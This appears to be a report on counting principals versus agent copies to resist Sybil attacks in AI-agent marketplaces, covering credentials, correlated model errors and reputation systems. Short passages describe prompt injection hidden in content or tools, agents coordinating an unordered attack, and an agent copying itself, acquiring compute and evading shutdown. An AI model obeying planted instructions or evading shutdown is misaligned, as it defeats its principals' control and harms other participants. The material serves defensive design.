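| Principals | 1 | The firm can set up subsidiaries, and an intruder can take over agents without changing the total |

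Instances are also hard to define. An agent may start a subagent that runs for a few seconds, or stop on one machine and resume on another.

Counting models helps in judging whether agents might fail together, because copies of one model may make the same mistakes. But a buyer and a seller can use the same model to negotiate against each other, and they shouldn't have to share a vote.

Principals usually come closest to Douceur's entities, because a principal can normally direct all its agents. But it is hard to find out which agents belong to which principal.

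### A map from identities to principals

Nag (2025), in *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges*, describes ownership as a function π that assigns each identity i to the one principal π(i) that controls it. If N is the set of all identities and Cₚ is the set that principal p controls, then p's share is

sₚ = |Cₚ| / |N|

Suppose the marketplace has 160 other customers with one account each. The firm then holds 80 of the 240 accounts, or one third, although it is one of 161 principals.

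If the marketplace knew π, it could give each principal one vote or one free sample, but it usually sees only the accounts. Nag proves that a rule can then be fair to identities and unfair to principals. For example, giving every account one free sample treats accounts equally, but the firm gets eighty samples and everyone else gets one.

### When splitting pays

A marketplace that doesn't know π could still be safe if its rules gave nobody a reason to split into several identities. Makoto Yokoo and colleagues studied such rules for online auctions in the early 2000s. They called a rule false-name-proof if a participant can never do better with several identities than by taking part honestly under one.

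Many well-designed auctions fail this test. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, each winner pays for the loss its presence causes the other bidders. This gives bidders with one identity each a reason to bid honestly. Suppose such an auction sells two hours of computing time. Ann wants both hours or nothing, and bids $100. Mallory also wants both, but they are worth only $80 to him.

1. If Mallory bids honestly through one agent, Ann wins and pays $80.
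2. Mallory instead sends two agents, and each bids $90 for a single hour. Together they bid $180, so they beat Ann.
3. Without the first agent, the best outcome for the other bidders would be worth $100, because Ann would win. With it, they get $90, the value of the second agent's bid. The first agent therefore pays $10, and by the same reasoning so does the second.

Mallory pays $20 for something worth $80 to him, and Ann, who valued it more, gets nothing.

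The seller could prevent this by selling the two hours only as a package, at the second-highest bid. Extra bids from Mallory could then only raise the price he pays. But if two buyers each wanted a single hour, one would have to go without while the other wasted an hour. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no false-name-proof auction for combinations of goods can always allocate the goods to the bidders who value them most.

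Voting is harder to fix. Voting by stake passes the test, but one vote per account fails. If accounts are free and have equal weight, a false-name-proof choice between two options can't depend on how many accounts support each one. The network could adopt an option that everybody supports and otherwise toss a coin, but then a single dissenter could force a coin toss.

Nag examines whether a principal stops benefiting from splitting into several identities when the market is large. He studies BRACE, a method for exchanging bundles of indivisible goods without money. As the number of identities grows, each one has less effect on prices, so it gains less and less by misreporting what it wants. Nag proves that the same is true of principals if every principal's share of the identities shrinks towards zero. If one principal keeps a third of the identities as the market grows, and can gain by misreporting,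 its gain never disappears. These results assume that prices respond smoothly to changes in demand, which BRACE doesn't guarantee.

Nag also calculates a cost that would deter splitting. In a market with n identities, holding k of them should cost at least

kKn^(−1/2 + ε) + Ck/n

where K and C are constants that depend on the market and ε is a small positive number. The first term covers what the identities could gain from misreporting separately, and the second covers their combined effect on prices. If the market becomes 100 times larger, the first term falls to about a tenth for each identity and the second to a hundredth. A large market could therefore deter splitting with a small fee, but only if the constants stay the same as it grows.

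### Binding an agent to its principal

Moltbook registered an owner for its agents, with an email address and an X account, but it didn't limit how many agents an owner could have or check that two owners were different people.

Registration relies on the platform's own records. Signed delegation lets an agent carry proof of its authority from one service to another:

1. The firm signs a statement that whoever holds a certain key may spend up to $500 on office supplies until Friday.
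2. The agent signs its orders with that key and attaches the statement.
3. If the agent gives part of the job to a subagent, it signs a narrower statement, for example allowing $50 for paper.
4. The marketplace follows the signatures back to the firm and counts all the orders against a single principal.

The signatures prove that the firm's key authorised the orders, but not that the firm has only one key. Somebody still has to verify the principals at the start of these chains.

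Websites can also verify operators. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes Web Bot Auth, which lets a bot prove its identity cryptographically to any site it visits. A site can then block a misbehaving agent service or complain to the company behind it. But if the service uses one identity for all its customers, the site can't tell whether a hundred requests came from a hundred people or from one.

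### AgentKit and x402

In March 2026, World, whose credentials rely on iris scans, launched AgentKit, which lets a verified person back several agents. Browserbase, which runs web browsers for AI agents, says that the person first registers a cryptocurrency wallet in a public directory called AgentBook. Any agent that signs with the wallet's private key can then prove that a verified human backs it.

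Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes how the search service counts free trial searches by person instead of by agent. Exa looks up an anonymous number for the person behind each agent, and agents with the same backer share one allowance. If the allowance were 100 searches, forty agents with the same backer would get 100 between them instead of 4,000.

An agent that has no backer or has used up its free searches can pay through x402. PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers* describes x402 as a protocol developed by Coinbase and Cloudflare that lets agents pay small amounts for access. The service replies to a request with a price, and the agent pays in a digital currency tied to the dollar.

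Exa doesn't need to know who is behind the paid searches. At a fixed price per search, forty agents pay the same total as one agent making all the searches, so a principal gains nothing by splitting its searches among them. Payment works for things that people may buy in any quantity, but not for things that each person should get only once, such as a vote, because a rich principal could buy as many as it wanted.

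AgentKit has the same weakness as the credentials it relies on. Someone who bought 50 World credentials could back 50 groups of agents, and each group would appear to have a different person behind it. So far the rewards for cheating are small, such as free searches from Exa or a better browser from Browserbase, so these uses don't show how well AgentKit would withstand an attacker trying to win an important vote.

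### Agents from different organisations

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, considers who can bind agents to principals and distinguishes three situations.

If one organisation runs all the agents, it can keep its own record of them. If several organisations have agreed on common rules, they can share an identity system that any of them can check. Reid and colleagues also recommend a shared log that nobody can secretly alter, in which each organisation signs the records of its own agents' actions. The signature prevents the organisation from later denying that it vouched for a record, though it doesn't prove the record is true.

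In an open environment, no authority can issue identities to everyone. A company can give credentials to agents on its own platform, but agents that people run on their own computers have no such issuer. An agent can therefore cheat someone and return under another name, as in Friedman and Resnick's model.

Reid and colleagues suggest giving each human principal at most one root credential and linking all of that person's agents to it. Suppose agents A, B and C all vouch for agent D, and all four belong to Mallory. A reputation system with access to these links could ignore the endorsements. Reid and colleagues say that no reputation system in use has the necessary protection against Sybil identities.

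The technical standards for such credentials are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues them to agents. Reid and colleagues compare the missing issuer to Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates for encrypted connections. The comparison fits signed delegation better than counting, because Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a domain name, and one person can own a thousand domain names. A similar service for agents would confirm that an agent holds a particular name, but not how many other names its principal holds.

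*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes discussions of standards at the San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical rules. One of the groups involved maintains OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app access to an account without sharing their password. Participants discussed how OAuth's identifiers have often blurred the difference between a program and one running copy of it. If an agent has forty copies, a service needs to know whether an identifier refers to the program or to a single copy.

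Flanagan points out that a service can often check whether an agent has permission to do something without knowing who gave it. That check may be enough for a single purchase, but for a vote the service also has to know whether two agents got their permission from the same person.

### Shell companies and borrowed employees

If companies count as principals, one person can become many principals by registering many companies. At $100 per registration, the 50 identities needed against 100 honest members would cost $5,000.

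A network could instead count the people who ultimately control each company. This would catch simple shell companies, but it would require reliable ownership records from every country involved. The network would also have to decide how to count a company with 10,000 shareholders, or two subsidiaries that share an owner but make decisions separately.

Counting only humans creates the opposite problem. A firm with 1,000 employees could ask each of them to back one of its agents. Every credential would belong to a different person, but the firm would control all 1,000 agents, much as Idena's operators controlled the accounts of the people they hired.

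### Chains of delegation

Alice might ask her assistant to book a holiday. The assistant asks a travel company's agent, which asks a price-comparison agent. If the price-comparison agent works for a thousand travellers at once, it has a thousand principals. Nag's function can't represent this, since it gives each identity exactly one principal. The travel company could give its agent a separate identity for each customer, but it would still control all of them. If the company were dishonest, a thousand principals would be acting as one entity.

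Permissions can also go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000 and then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a deal above the new limit. They recommend checking permissions again just before any commitment and allowing a cooling-off period afterwards.

Each organisation may have records of only its own part of the chain. If something goes wrong, investigators can't trace the action back to a principal unless they can join those records.

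### Hijacked agents

Linking agents to principals shows who is supposed to control them. The database that Wiz found contained the secret keys of every agent on Moltbook. An intruder could have used those keys to control all 1.5 million identities, which belonged to 17,000 owners, without changing the ownership records.

An attacker doesn't always need keys, because an agent may obey instructions hidden in something it reads. Li cites a Simula Research Laboratory finding that 2.6 percent of Moltbook's content contained such instructions. Reid and colleagues describe how a compromised tool could spread such instructions to agents at dozens of organisations connected only by their use of it. All those agents would still have valid credentials from different principals.

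AgentKit is exposed to both kinds of attack. An agent using stolen wallet keys would look as if the wallet's owner had chosen to back it, and an agent that obeyed hidden instructions would still have its owner's backing.

Principals can limit the damage by giving agents small budgets and narrow permissions. They can also cancel a credential, but Reid and colleagues note that an open network has no reliable way to notify everyone who might check the credential. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which is inconvenient for agents that run for months.

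### Counting people without identifying them

An agent's requests can reveal more about its user than the user's browsing does. Flanagan gives the example of a user asking an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If services could link all of a person's agents, they could learn a great deal about their plans.

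To count principals, a service only needs to know whether two agents have the same principal. The nullifiers used in personhood credentials can show this without letting other services link the accounts. AgentKit may protect privacy less, because an agent that signs with the same wallet on two sites gives both the same address.

Flanagan suggests that the strongest reason to identify agents is to determine who is liable when something goes wrong. Assigning liability requires a name, or at least someone who can find it out. A marketplace might therefore need to know who is behind an agent that signs contracts, while a forum could manage by limiting each person to three agents without learning who they are.

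### Agents that nobody is directing

An agent may act for hours or days without instructions from its owner. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners shape their agents on Moltbook by writing files that describe each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some owners may specify nearly everything in these files, while others leave the agent a lot of freedom.

Li tried to find out which agents were acting without human direction. Moltbook's agents normally run at regular intervals, often every four hours, so irregular posting suggests a person has intervened. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the time between posts by the average time between posts. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent had a ratio below 0.5, which Li treats as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8 percent had a ratio above 1, which Li treats as a sign of human influence.

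A 44-hour shutdown provided some support for this method. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, and 87.7 percent of accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. But regular timing shows only that something is running on a schedule. A person could write a hundred advertisements and have a program post one every four hours.

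A network that gives each principal one vote doesn't have to decide how independent each agent is. Whoever started an agent can still be its principal while it runs unattended, so forty unattended copies with the same principal share one vote. Counting principals becomes inadequate when agents from different principals start working together without anyone's instructions, because the network still counts their votes separately.

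Principals may also lose control of their own agents. For example, a company's agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another might find a way to communicate and coordinate an attack that nobody at the company had ordered. A limit per principal would still restrict their votes, because they would all trace back to one company.

Reid and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which an agent copies itself, obtains its own computing power and avoids being shut down. If the copies can use only their original principal's credential, they still count as one participant. They could escape that limit by buying credentials or paying people to back them. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations cap their agents' spending, computing resources and number of copies, but an organisation can't enforce those caps on computers it doesn't control.

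## When does another copy of an agent add evidence?

A network may count its participants to divide influence among them or to pool their evidence. Suppose the marketplace for office supplies lets customers vote on how to spend a shared fund. Each customer should have one vote, so the marketplace needs to know which agents belong to which principal. Suppose it also asks the customers' agents whether a new supplier is a fraud. If 100 honest customers send one agent each, and all the agents run the same model and read the same news article, their answers give the marketplace little more evidence than one would.

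### Reports that add nothing

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it carries no information about the question beyond the reports already held. If Θ is the unknown fact, R the reports already held and Z the new report, the condition is

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

where I measures how much Z tells someone about Θ if they already have R. The new report may come from a different person, use different words and make a different argument. It may also be completely honest. If one agent reads an article and another agent summarises the first one's answer, the summary usually adds nothing. But if the second agent corrects a mistake using something it learned in training, it does add evidence, even if its instructions were only to summarise.

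The text of the reports can't in general show whether they share an origin. Suppose fraud and honesty seem equally likely at first, and two reports, each from a source that is right 70 percent of the time, both say "fraud". If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability of fraud is 70 percent. If the two are independent, it is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5 percent.

The marketplace receives the same two reports in both cases, so no rule that uses only the reports can give the correct answer in both. The best compromise, about 77 percent, is off by about 7 percentage points in each case.

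Similar wording can suggest that two reports share a source, but it doesn't prove it. Two inspectors who visited the supplier separately might both write that the warehouse was empty. Two agents might also describe the same article quite differently, so different wording doesn't prove that their sources were independent.

### What 32 copies are worth

When several agents read the same document, the reports after the first can still add evidence. Agents sometimes misread a document, and averaging several readings removes some of those mistakes. Averaging can't remove a mistake in the document itself, however many agents read it.

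Suppose there are m reports, the error in each has variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m²:

[mv + m(m − 1)ρv] / m² = v[1 + ρ(m − 1)] / m

The average of k independent reports has variance v/k. The two are equal when

k = m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

so k is the effective number of reports. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in the same neighbourhood often give similar answers. Bara shows that it measures the evidence exactly if the errors follow a normal distribution and all have the same variance and correlation. In other cases, it is an approximation.

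With a correlation of 0.7, 32 reports are worth 32 / 22.7, or about 1.4 independent reports. As the number of reports grows, this value approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so it can't exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

| Correlation | 2 reports | 8 reports | 32 reports | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 32 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.43 |

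### A test with invented companies

Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. Each agent read a short memo about a company and had to work out its total revenue from three figures, two of which required some arithmetic. The memos were somewhat inaccurate. The companies were fictional, so the model couldn't know the answers from training.

For each company, a program combined the agents' estimates into a range that should have contained the true revenue 95 percent of the time. When the program treated all reports as independent, a range based on one report contained the true figure 94.0 percent of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, this fell to 26.3 percent, because the extra reports made the range much narrower but hardly made the combined estimate more accurate.

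Basing each report on an independent memo solved the problem. The range contained the true figure 40.0 percent of the time when all 16 reports used the same memo, and 92.7 percent of the time when each used a different one. A program that knew which memo each report came from also reached 92.7 percent with 16 different memos.

When the reports shared a source, knowing that source wasn't quite enough, because copies of the model also tended to misread a memo in the same way. Their reading errors had a correlation of about 0.72. Combined with the memo's own inaccuracy, this implies an overall correlation of about 0.81, so 32 reports were worth only about 1.2 independent ones. If the agents had misread the memos independently, 32 reports would have been worth about 2.8. A program that allowed for both kinds of error stayed close to 95 percent throughout. This correction's settings came from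 separate data, but Bara decided to test it only after the simpler one fell short.

Removing near-duplicates worked badly. Bara tried a program that grouped reports by the similarity of their written explanations and counted each group once. For each of 200 companies, the program received four reports, based on either one memo or four. Bara replaced the agents' explanations with standard texts, in either similar or different wording, but kept their estimates the same. Switching between similar and different wording changed the average number of groups by 1.4. Going from one memo to four changed it by only 0.04, which could easily be chance.

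Making the definition of "similar" stricter or looser didn't help. At every setting, the program had an error rate of about 85 percent or higher for wrongly merging reports from different memos, wrongly separating reports from the same memo, or both.

The study is a single-author preprint that used one small model and one kind of invented document. The rewording was deliberately artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often similar wording would mislead a program in ordinary use. But the argument about the two "fraud" reports doesn't depend on the experiment.

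A network could ask agents to record their sources, but an agent that wants its report to count for more has a reason to hide that it shares a source with others. Agents that cite different articles may also be relying on the same unnamed informant. And if documents take little effort to create, Mallory can write 16 false memos and have 16 agents each cite a different one, which is a Sybil attack on the sources.

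### Sharing weight among near-copies

Similarity is more useful for limiting influence. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes clone-robust weighting to stop a campaign from filling a news feed with variations of one message. Under this method, adding near-copies of a post hardly changes the weight of unrelated posts.

The method needs some measure of the distance between posts. In its simplest version, it works as follows:

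1. Choose a distance and link all posts that are closer together than that.
2. Treat linked posts as copies if they have exactly the same neighbours.
3. Give every group of copies the same total weight and divide it equally within the group.
4. Repeat this for all distances up to a maximum, and average the results.

Averaging avoids having to decide exactly how similar two posts must be to count as copies.

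Suppose a feed has ten unrelated posts, one of them Mallory's, and he adds 90 exact copies of it. If all posts have equal weight, his message gets 91 percent of the feed. Under clone-robust weighting it gets 10 percent, the same as before. Berriaud and colleagues prove a limit on the combined share of near-copies that depends on how much the copies differ, not on how many there are. Mallory could escape the limit by making his messages less alike, but they might then no longer seem to support the same claim.

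In a small simulation, 20 variants of one post took up nearly half the feed under equal weights. Under the new method, they took up only about as much as a few independent posts. Six similar posts from independent users also lost weight. Berriaud and colleagues acknowledge that any such method penalises genuine agreement that looks like a campaign.

That may be an acceptable tradeoff for keeping a news feed varied, but it can be a serious mistake when weighing evidence. If six inspectors visit the supplier separately and all find an empty warehouse, their agreement is strong evidence of fraud, yet clone-robust weighting would count them as little more than one inspector.

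### Different models, similar mistakes

Principals who use different models may not provide independent evidence, because the models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

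*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. By the formula above, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Ambiguous items explain only part of this, because the figure rose only to 2.7 on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

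Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Their three leading models from different companies were right about 92 percent of the time, but their errors overlapped so much that together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Less capable open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, made more mistakes but shared fewer of them with the leading models. *SynthAVE* (2026) used the same formula to calculate the equivalent number of independent judges for models that checked product descriptions.

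| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open-weight models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading models and 5 open-weight ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

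A higher effective number doesn't guarantee better decisions. The mixed group of eleven was worth 3.8 judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, versus 93.3 percent for the three leading models. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that when answers are simply right or wrong, the formula directly compares the variances of average errors only if every judge's errors have the same variance.

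Different models still tend to add more evidence than copies of one model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when small models estimated unknown quantities, the correlation between two answers was 0.73 to 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 if they came from different models. Some pairs of models may be close to independent. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12 over 62 tasks.

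That result doesn't seem to hold for every kind of task. Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair in Kohli's study, at 0.60. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts, the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.74, while human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. A correlation that a network measures on one set of questions therefore may not apply to others.

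### Honest principals who fail together

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) argues that correlated errors undermine Byzantine fault tolerance because the classical theory assumes independent failures. The proofs themselves require only a limit on the number of faults, but correlated failures make that limit harder to believe, as Castro and Liskov warned.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts an agent as Byzantine even if it follows the protocol but gives wrong answers. Suppose 100 honest principals have one agent each, and every agent is wrong on 5 percent of questions. A one-third bound breaks if 34 or more agents are wrong on the same question. If their errors were independent, the chance of this would be less than one in a billion billion. But if 40 of the principals use the same model and its copies always fail together, the bound breaks on at least one question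 in 20, even though there are no attackers and nobody has a second identity.

Those 40 agents are not faulty by Castro and Liskov's definition, because they follow the protocol and never back two conflicting decisions. The quorums still overlap, so the network can't finalise two different answers, but it can finalise a wrong one. If all 100 agents start with the same wrong answer, an agreement protocol requires them to settle on it.

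A weakness in a shared model can also cause faults in the stricter sense. If a hidden instruction makes one copy sign conflicting votes, the same instruction may well work on the other 39. The attacker would then have 40 votes from 40 different principals.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* proposes choosing a mixture of models for each decision. This could keep any single model below a third of the votes, but models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. In a fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors with the original judge. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the effective number fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

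A fault bound also depends on how often many models fail at once, and correlations between pairs aren't enough to determine that. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and no two models' errors are correlated. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 67 models from 21 developers on 330 mathematics questions. All 67 failed on the same 17 questions, or 5.2 percent, more than twice the 2.3 percent that a statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. But on those questions, 67 honest principals could each have chosen a different model and all been wrong. An attacker who can influence what the network has to decide could look for such questions.

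## Which defences would hold in an open population of AI agents?

Suppose AI agents trade on an online marketplace and vote on its rules, and a random committee of 30 settles disputes. Three hundred honest principals run one agent each, and one attacker, Mallory, runs 600. His influence depends on what the marketplace counts:

| Counted by | Mallory's share | Expected seats out of 30 | What he needs to reach one third |
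|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 600 of 900, or 66.7% | 20 | 150 agents |
| Principal | 1 of 301, or 0.3% | 0.1 | To pass as 150 principals |
| Stake | His share of the deposits, for example 10% | 3 | Half as much as all honest deposits combined |

Ten seats are enough to break a one-third fault bound. Mallory is almost certain to get them if the draw is by instance. If the draw is weighted by stake and he holds 10 percent, he gets them about once in 2,200 draws. If the draw is by principal, he can get at most one seat, and about nine committees in ten don't include him.

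Counting principals therefore works best, as long as Mallory can't pose as many different people. If the marketplace relies on personhood credentials, he can rent 149 of them and add his own, which gives him 150 of 450, exactly the one third he needs for an attack. At $30 each, the alleged price of a World credential in 2023, the attack costs $4,470. If he only needs people to show up once for half an hour, it costs about $54, at the 36 cents each estimated for Idena's hired workers.

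Capturing a single committee takes fewer credentials. With 74 rented ones, Mallory has 75 of 375, or 20 percent, and he gets ten or more seats on about one committee in 19. If the marketplace draws a new committee every day, he can expect to capture one about every three weeks.

### Computing power and deposits

Computing power is a weak limit on agents because large operators already own or rent so much of it. Under the scheme in which every identity completes a ten-second calculation each hour, one fast core can keep about seven identities active. Mallory would need 22 cores for 150 identities, which would cost roughly $4 a month. A company that runs 600 agents may well have that much capacity idle. If votes were proportional to computing power, as in Bitcoin, the largest operators wouldn't need extra identities.

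Deposits work better, since copying an agent doesn't copy its money. If every honest principal deposits $100, Mallory needs $15,000 to reach one third, whether he runs one agent or 600. But any firm that deposited $15,000 would have as much influence as 150 other members. The threat of confiscation also does little to deter dishonest product reviews, because the dishonesty is hard to prove.

### Tests that a copy can pass

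If one agent passes a test of skill, its copies will probably pass too, so an attacker needs only one agent that can pass. A test that only humans could pass would also exclude honest agents, unless their owners took it for them. Passing would then amount to holding a personhood credential, which people can rent out.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes personhood checks for certain economic activities, such as schemes meant to benefit human users. The checks suit this purpose better than they suit voting. Someone who rents a credential to claim a second free trial gains only that trial, but someone who rents 149 credentials to vote can block every decision in the marketplace.

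### Joining at machine speed

Software can join and leave within seconds, which speeds up the join-leave attack. If the marketplace divides its 300 honest agents into ten groups of 30, Mallory needs about 310 joins to outnumber the honest members of one group, which takes half a minute at ten joins a second. Reshuffling the groups wouldn't help, because two thirds of all the agents are his.

Rapid turnover also makes membership lists inaccurate. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, simulated 200 agents looking for partners while others went offline. With a central registry, the success rate fell from 100 percent to 87.5 percent at the highest turnover, because the registry still listed agents that had left. Sending requests directly to agents interested in the topic kept the rate at 100 percent. An agreement protocol with an outdated list would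 similarly wait for votes from agents that no longer exist.

### ERC-8004: a registry in use

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Unlike the simulated systems described below, it has been in use since January 2026. One registry gives agents identities and another stores ratings of their work. A third, for independent checks of that work, had not launched on the main networks by mid-May. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents were final, although developers often use drafts.

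*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3 percent of the agents on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created 15,607 agents, almost half of the agents on that blockchain. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that registrations on blockchain-based AI markets had passed 550,000 by October.

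The ownership records don't show how many principals there are. An account linked to the Nookplot platform received 6,975 newly registered agents, which made it look like a very large owner, but it passed nearly all of them on to different addresses. On BNB Smart Chain, ownership was spread fairly evenly, yet 85 percent of the agents with usable descriptions had one of two standard texts. The owners of those agents could be thousands of customers of the same services or a few people with many wallets.

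The ratings are even less reliable. Owners can't rate their own agents from the same address, but they can from a new wallet. Reviewers don't have to show they have used an agent, and on each blockchain at least 98.7 percent of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

The registry's summary function takes a plain average and accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still raise an average of m over n ratings to a target τ by adding

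n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 85 needs five more to reach 90. The median agent needed only one, which cost $0.0027 on Base and $0.055 on Ethereum.

ERC-8004's specification warns against averaging everyone's ratings and leaves users to decide which reviewers to trust. Its designers expected others to build systems for judging reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such systems existed yet.

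Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil reviewers by tracing where each reviewer's wallet got its first money and grouping wallets with a common source. This flagged 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base. Strangers can get their first coins from the same exchange, so a common source doesn't prove common control. But if each group is under common control, 86.8 percent of the rated agents on Base have no independent ratings. Little money has been at stake so far. Among the agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received 70 cents.

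Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence that a reviewer and an agent have dealt with each other, and limiting influence per principal instead of per address. Mallory could meet the first requirement by having his 600 agents pay one another, which would create genuine receipts and lose him only the transaction fees. The agents could then all rate one another, giving 359,400 ratings for about $970 at Base's prices. A limit per principal would reduce all these ratings to one person's opinion, but the marketplace would have to know that the agents were his.

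### Simulated reputation systems

Several researchers have simulated reputation systems designed for agents. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) ranks agents by how often others use them and how well they perform. In a simulation of 100 agents, a group of five to ten colluders kept calling one another to appear popular. They received 11 to 12 percent of the total score under this combined ranking, compared with 14 to 17 percent when the ranking used popularity alone and 8 to 9 percent when it used performance alone.

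The colluders faked demand but not results. In practice, agents would report on the quality of one another's work, so Mallory's agents could also claim that every job had gone perfectly. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest random audits to catch false reports.

They also prove that colluders' share of the popularity score can't exceed

α + (1 − α)v

where v is their share of the score that agents start with, and α is the weight given to usage. If all agents start equal, Mallory's v is two thirds. With α at 0.85, a common choice for ranking web pages, the limit is 95 percent, which hardly restricts him. Giving verified agents a larger starting score would reduce v, but the marketplace would again need a way to verify them.

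Zhang, Ma and colleagues simulated attackers who earned a good reputation for writing code, partly by praising one another, and then did bad work as security reviewers. The simulation had 100 agents and five kinds of work:

| How customers chose an agent | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 21.8% |
| One reputation score for all work | 37.6% |
| A separate score for each kind of work | 21.6% |
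| Linked scores, with deposits confiscated for proven fraud | 2.9% |

A single score was worse than choosing at random because the attackers' reputation carried over to work they intended to do badly. Confiscating deposits produced most of the improvement in the last row. Without it, 33.3 percent of attacks succeeded against the linked scores.

This result depends on reliable evidence of fraud, which the simulation supplied. The system had a false-positive rate of 54.9 percent, which by the usual definition means it wrongly flagged more than half of the honest agents. Zhang, Ma and colleagues say that real use would require better thresholds, a way to appeal, and human or institutional oversight of serious penalties.

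Another approach limits the influence of each identity. In *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), agents vote on what to include in a shared knowledge base. An agent with a good record has a more heavily weighted vote, but every vote's weight stays between a fixed minimum and maximum. Newcomers start at the minimum and can't review others' work. In a simulation of 100 agents under difficult conditions, 80.7 percent of accepted entries were correct, compared with 74.0 percent under simple majority voting. Johnson left a full analysis of deliberate attacks for later work.

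A minimum weight per identity gives an attacker something to multiply. Suppose h honest agents all have the maximum weight, W times the minimum, and s attacking agents have the minimum. The attacker's share is s / (s + hW), which stays below one third only if

W > 2s/h.

The maximum has to be more than four times the minimum against Mallory's 600 agents, and more than 40 times if he runs 6,000. Making newcomers wait before they can vote delays him, but his agents can all build up their records at the same time.

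Johnson also points out that a ban has few social consequences for an agent, and that many agents don't remember being punished. The system therefore has to enforce bans itself. If it bans only the identity, Mallory can start another copy.

### Limiting losses instead of identities

For payments, a marketplace can limit how much money an attacker can take instead of how many agents the attacker runs. Zhang, Luo and Kate built a prototype of this, AgentValve, in which agents extend one another a limited amount of trust, measured in money. A payment goes through only if chains of trust with enough unused capacity connect the buyer to the seller. The system reserves that capacity until the buyer reports on the service, then frees it if the report is good or counts it as used if the report is bad.

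If the 300 honest agents together extend $500 of trust to Mallory's agents, they can't have more than $500 at risk with him at any moment, however many agents he runs. In tests with up to 10,000 simulated Sybil identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit. SumUp, an earlier system, used a similar method to limit an attacker's votes.

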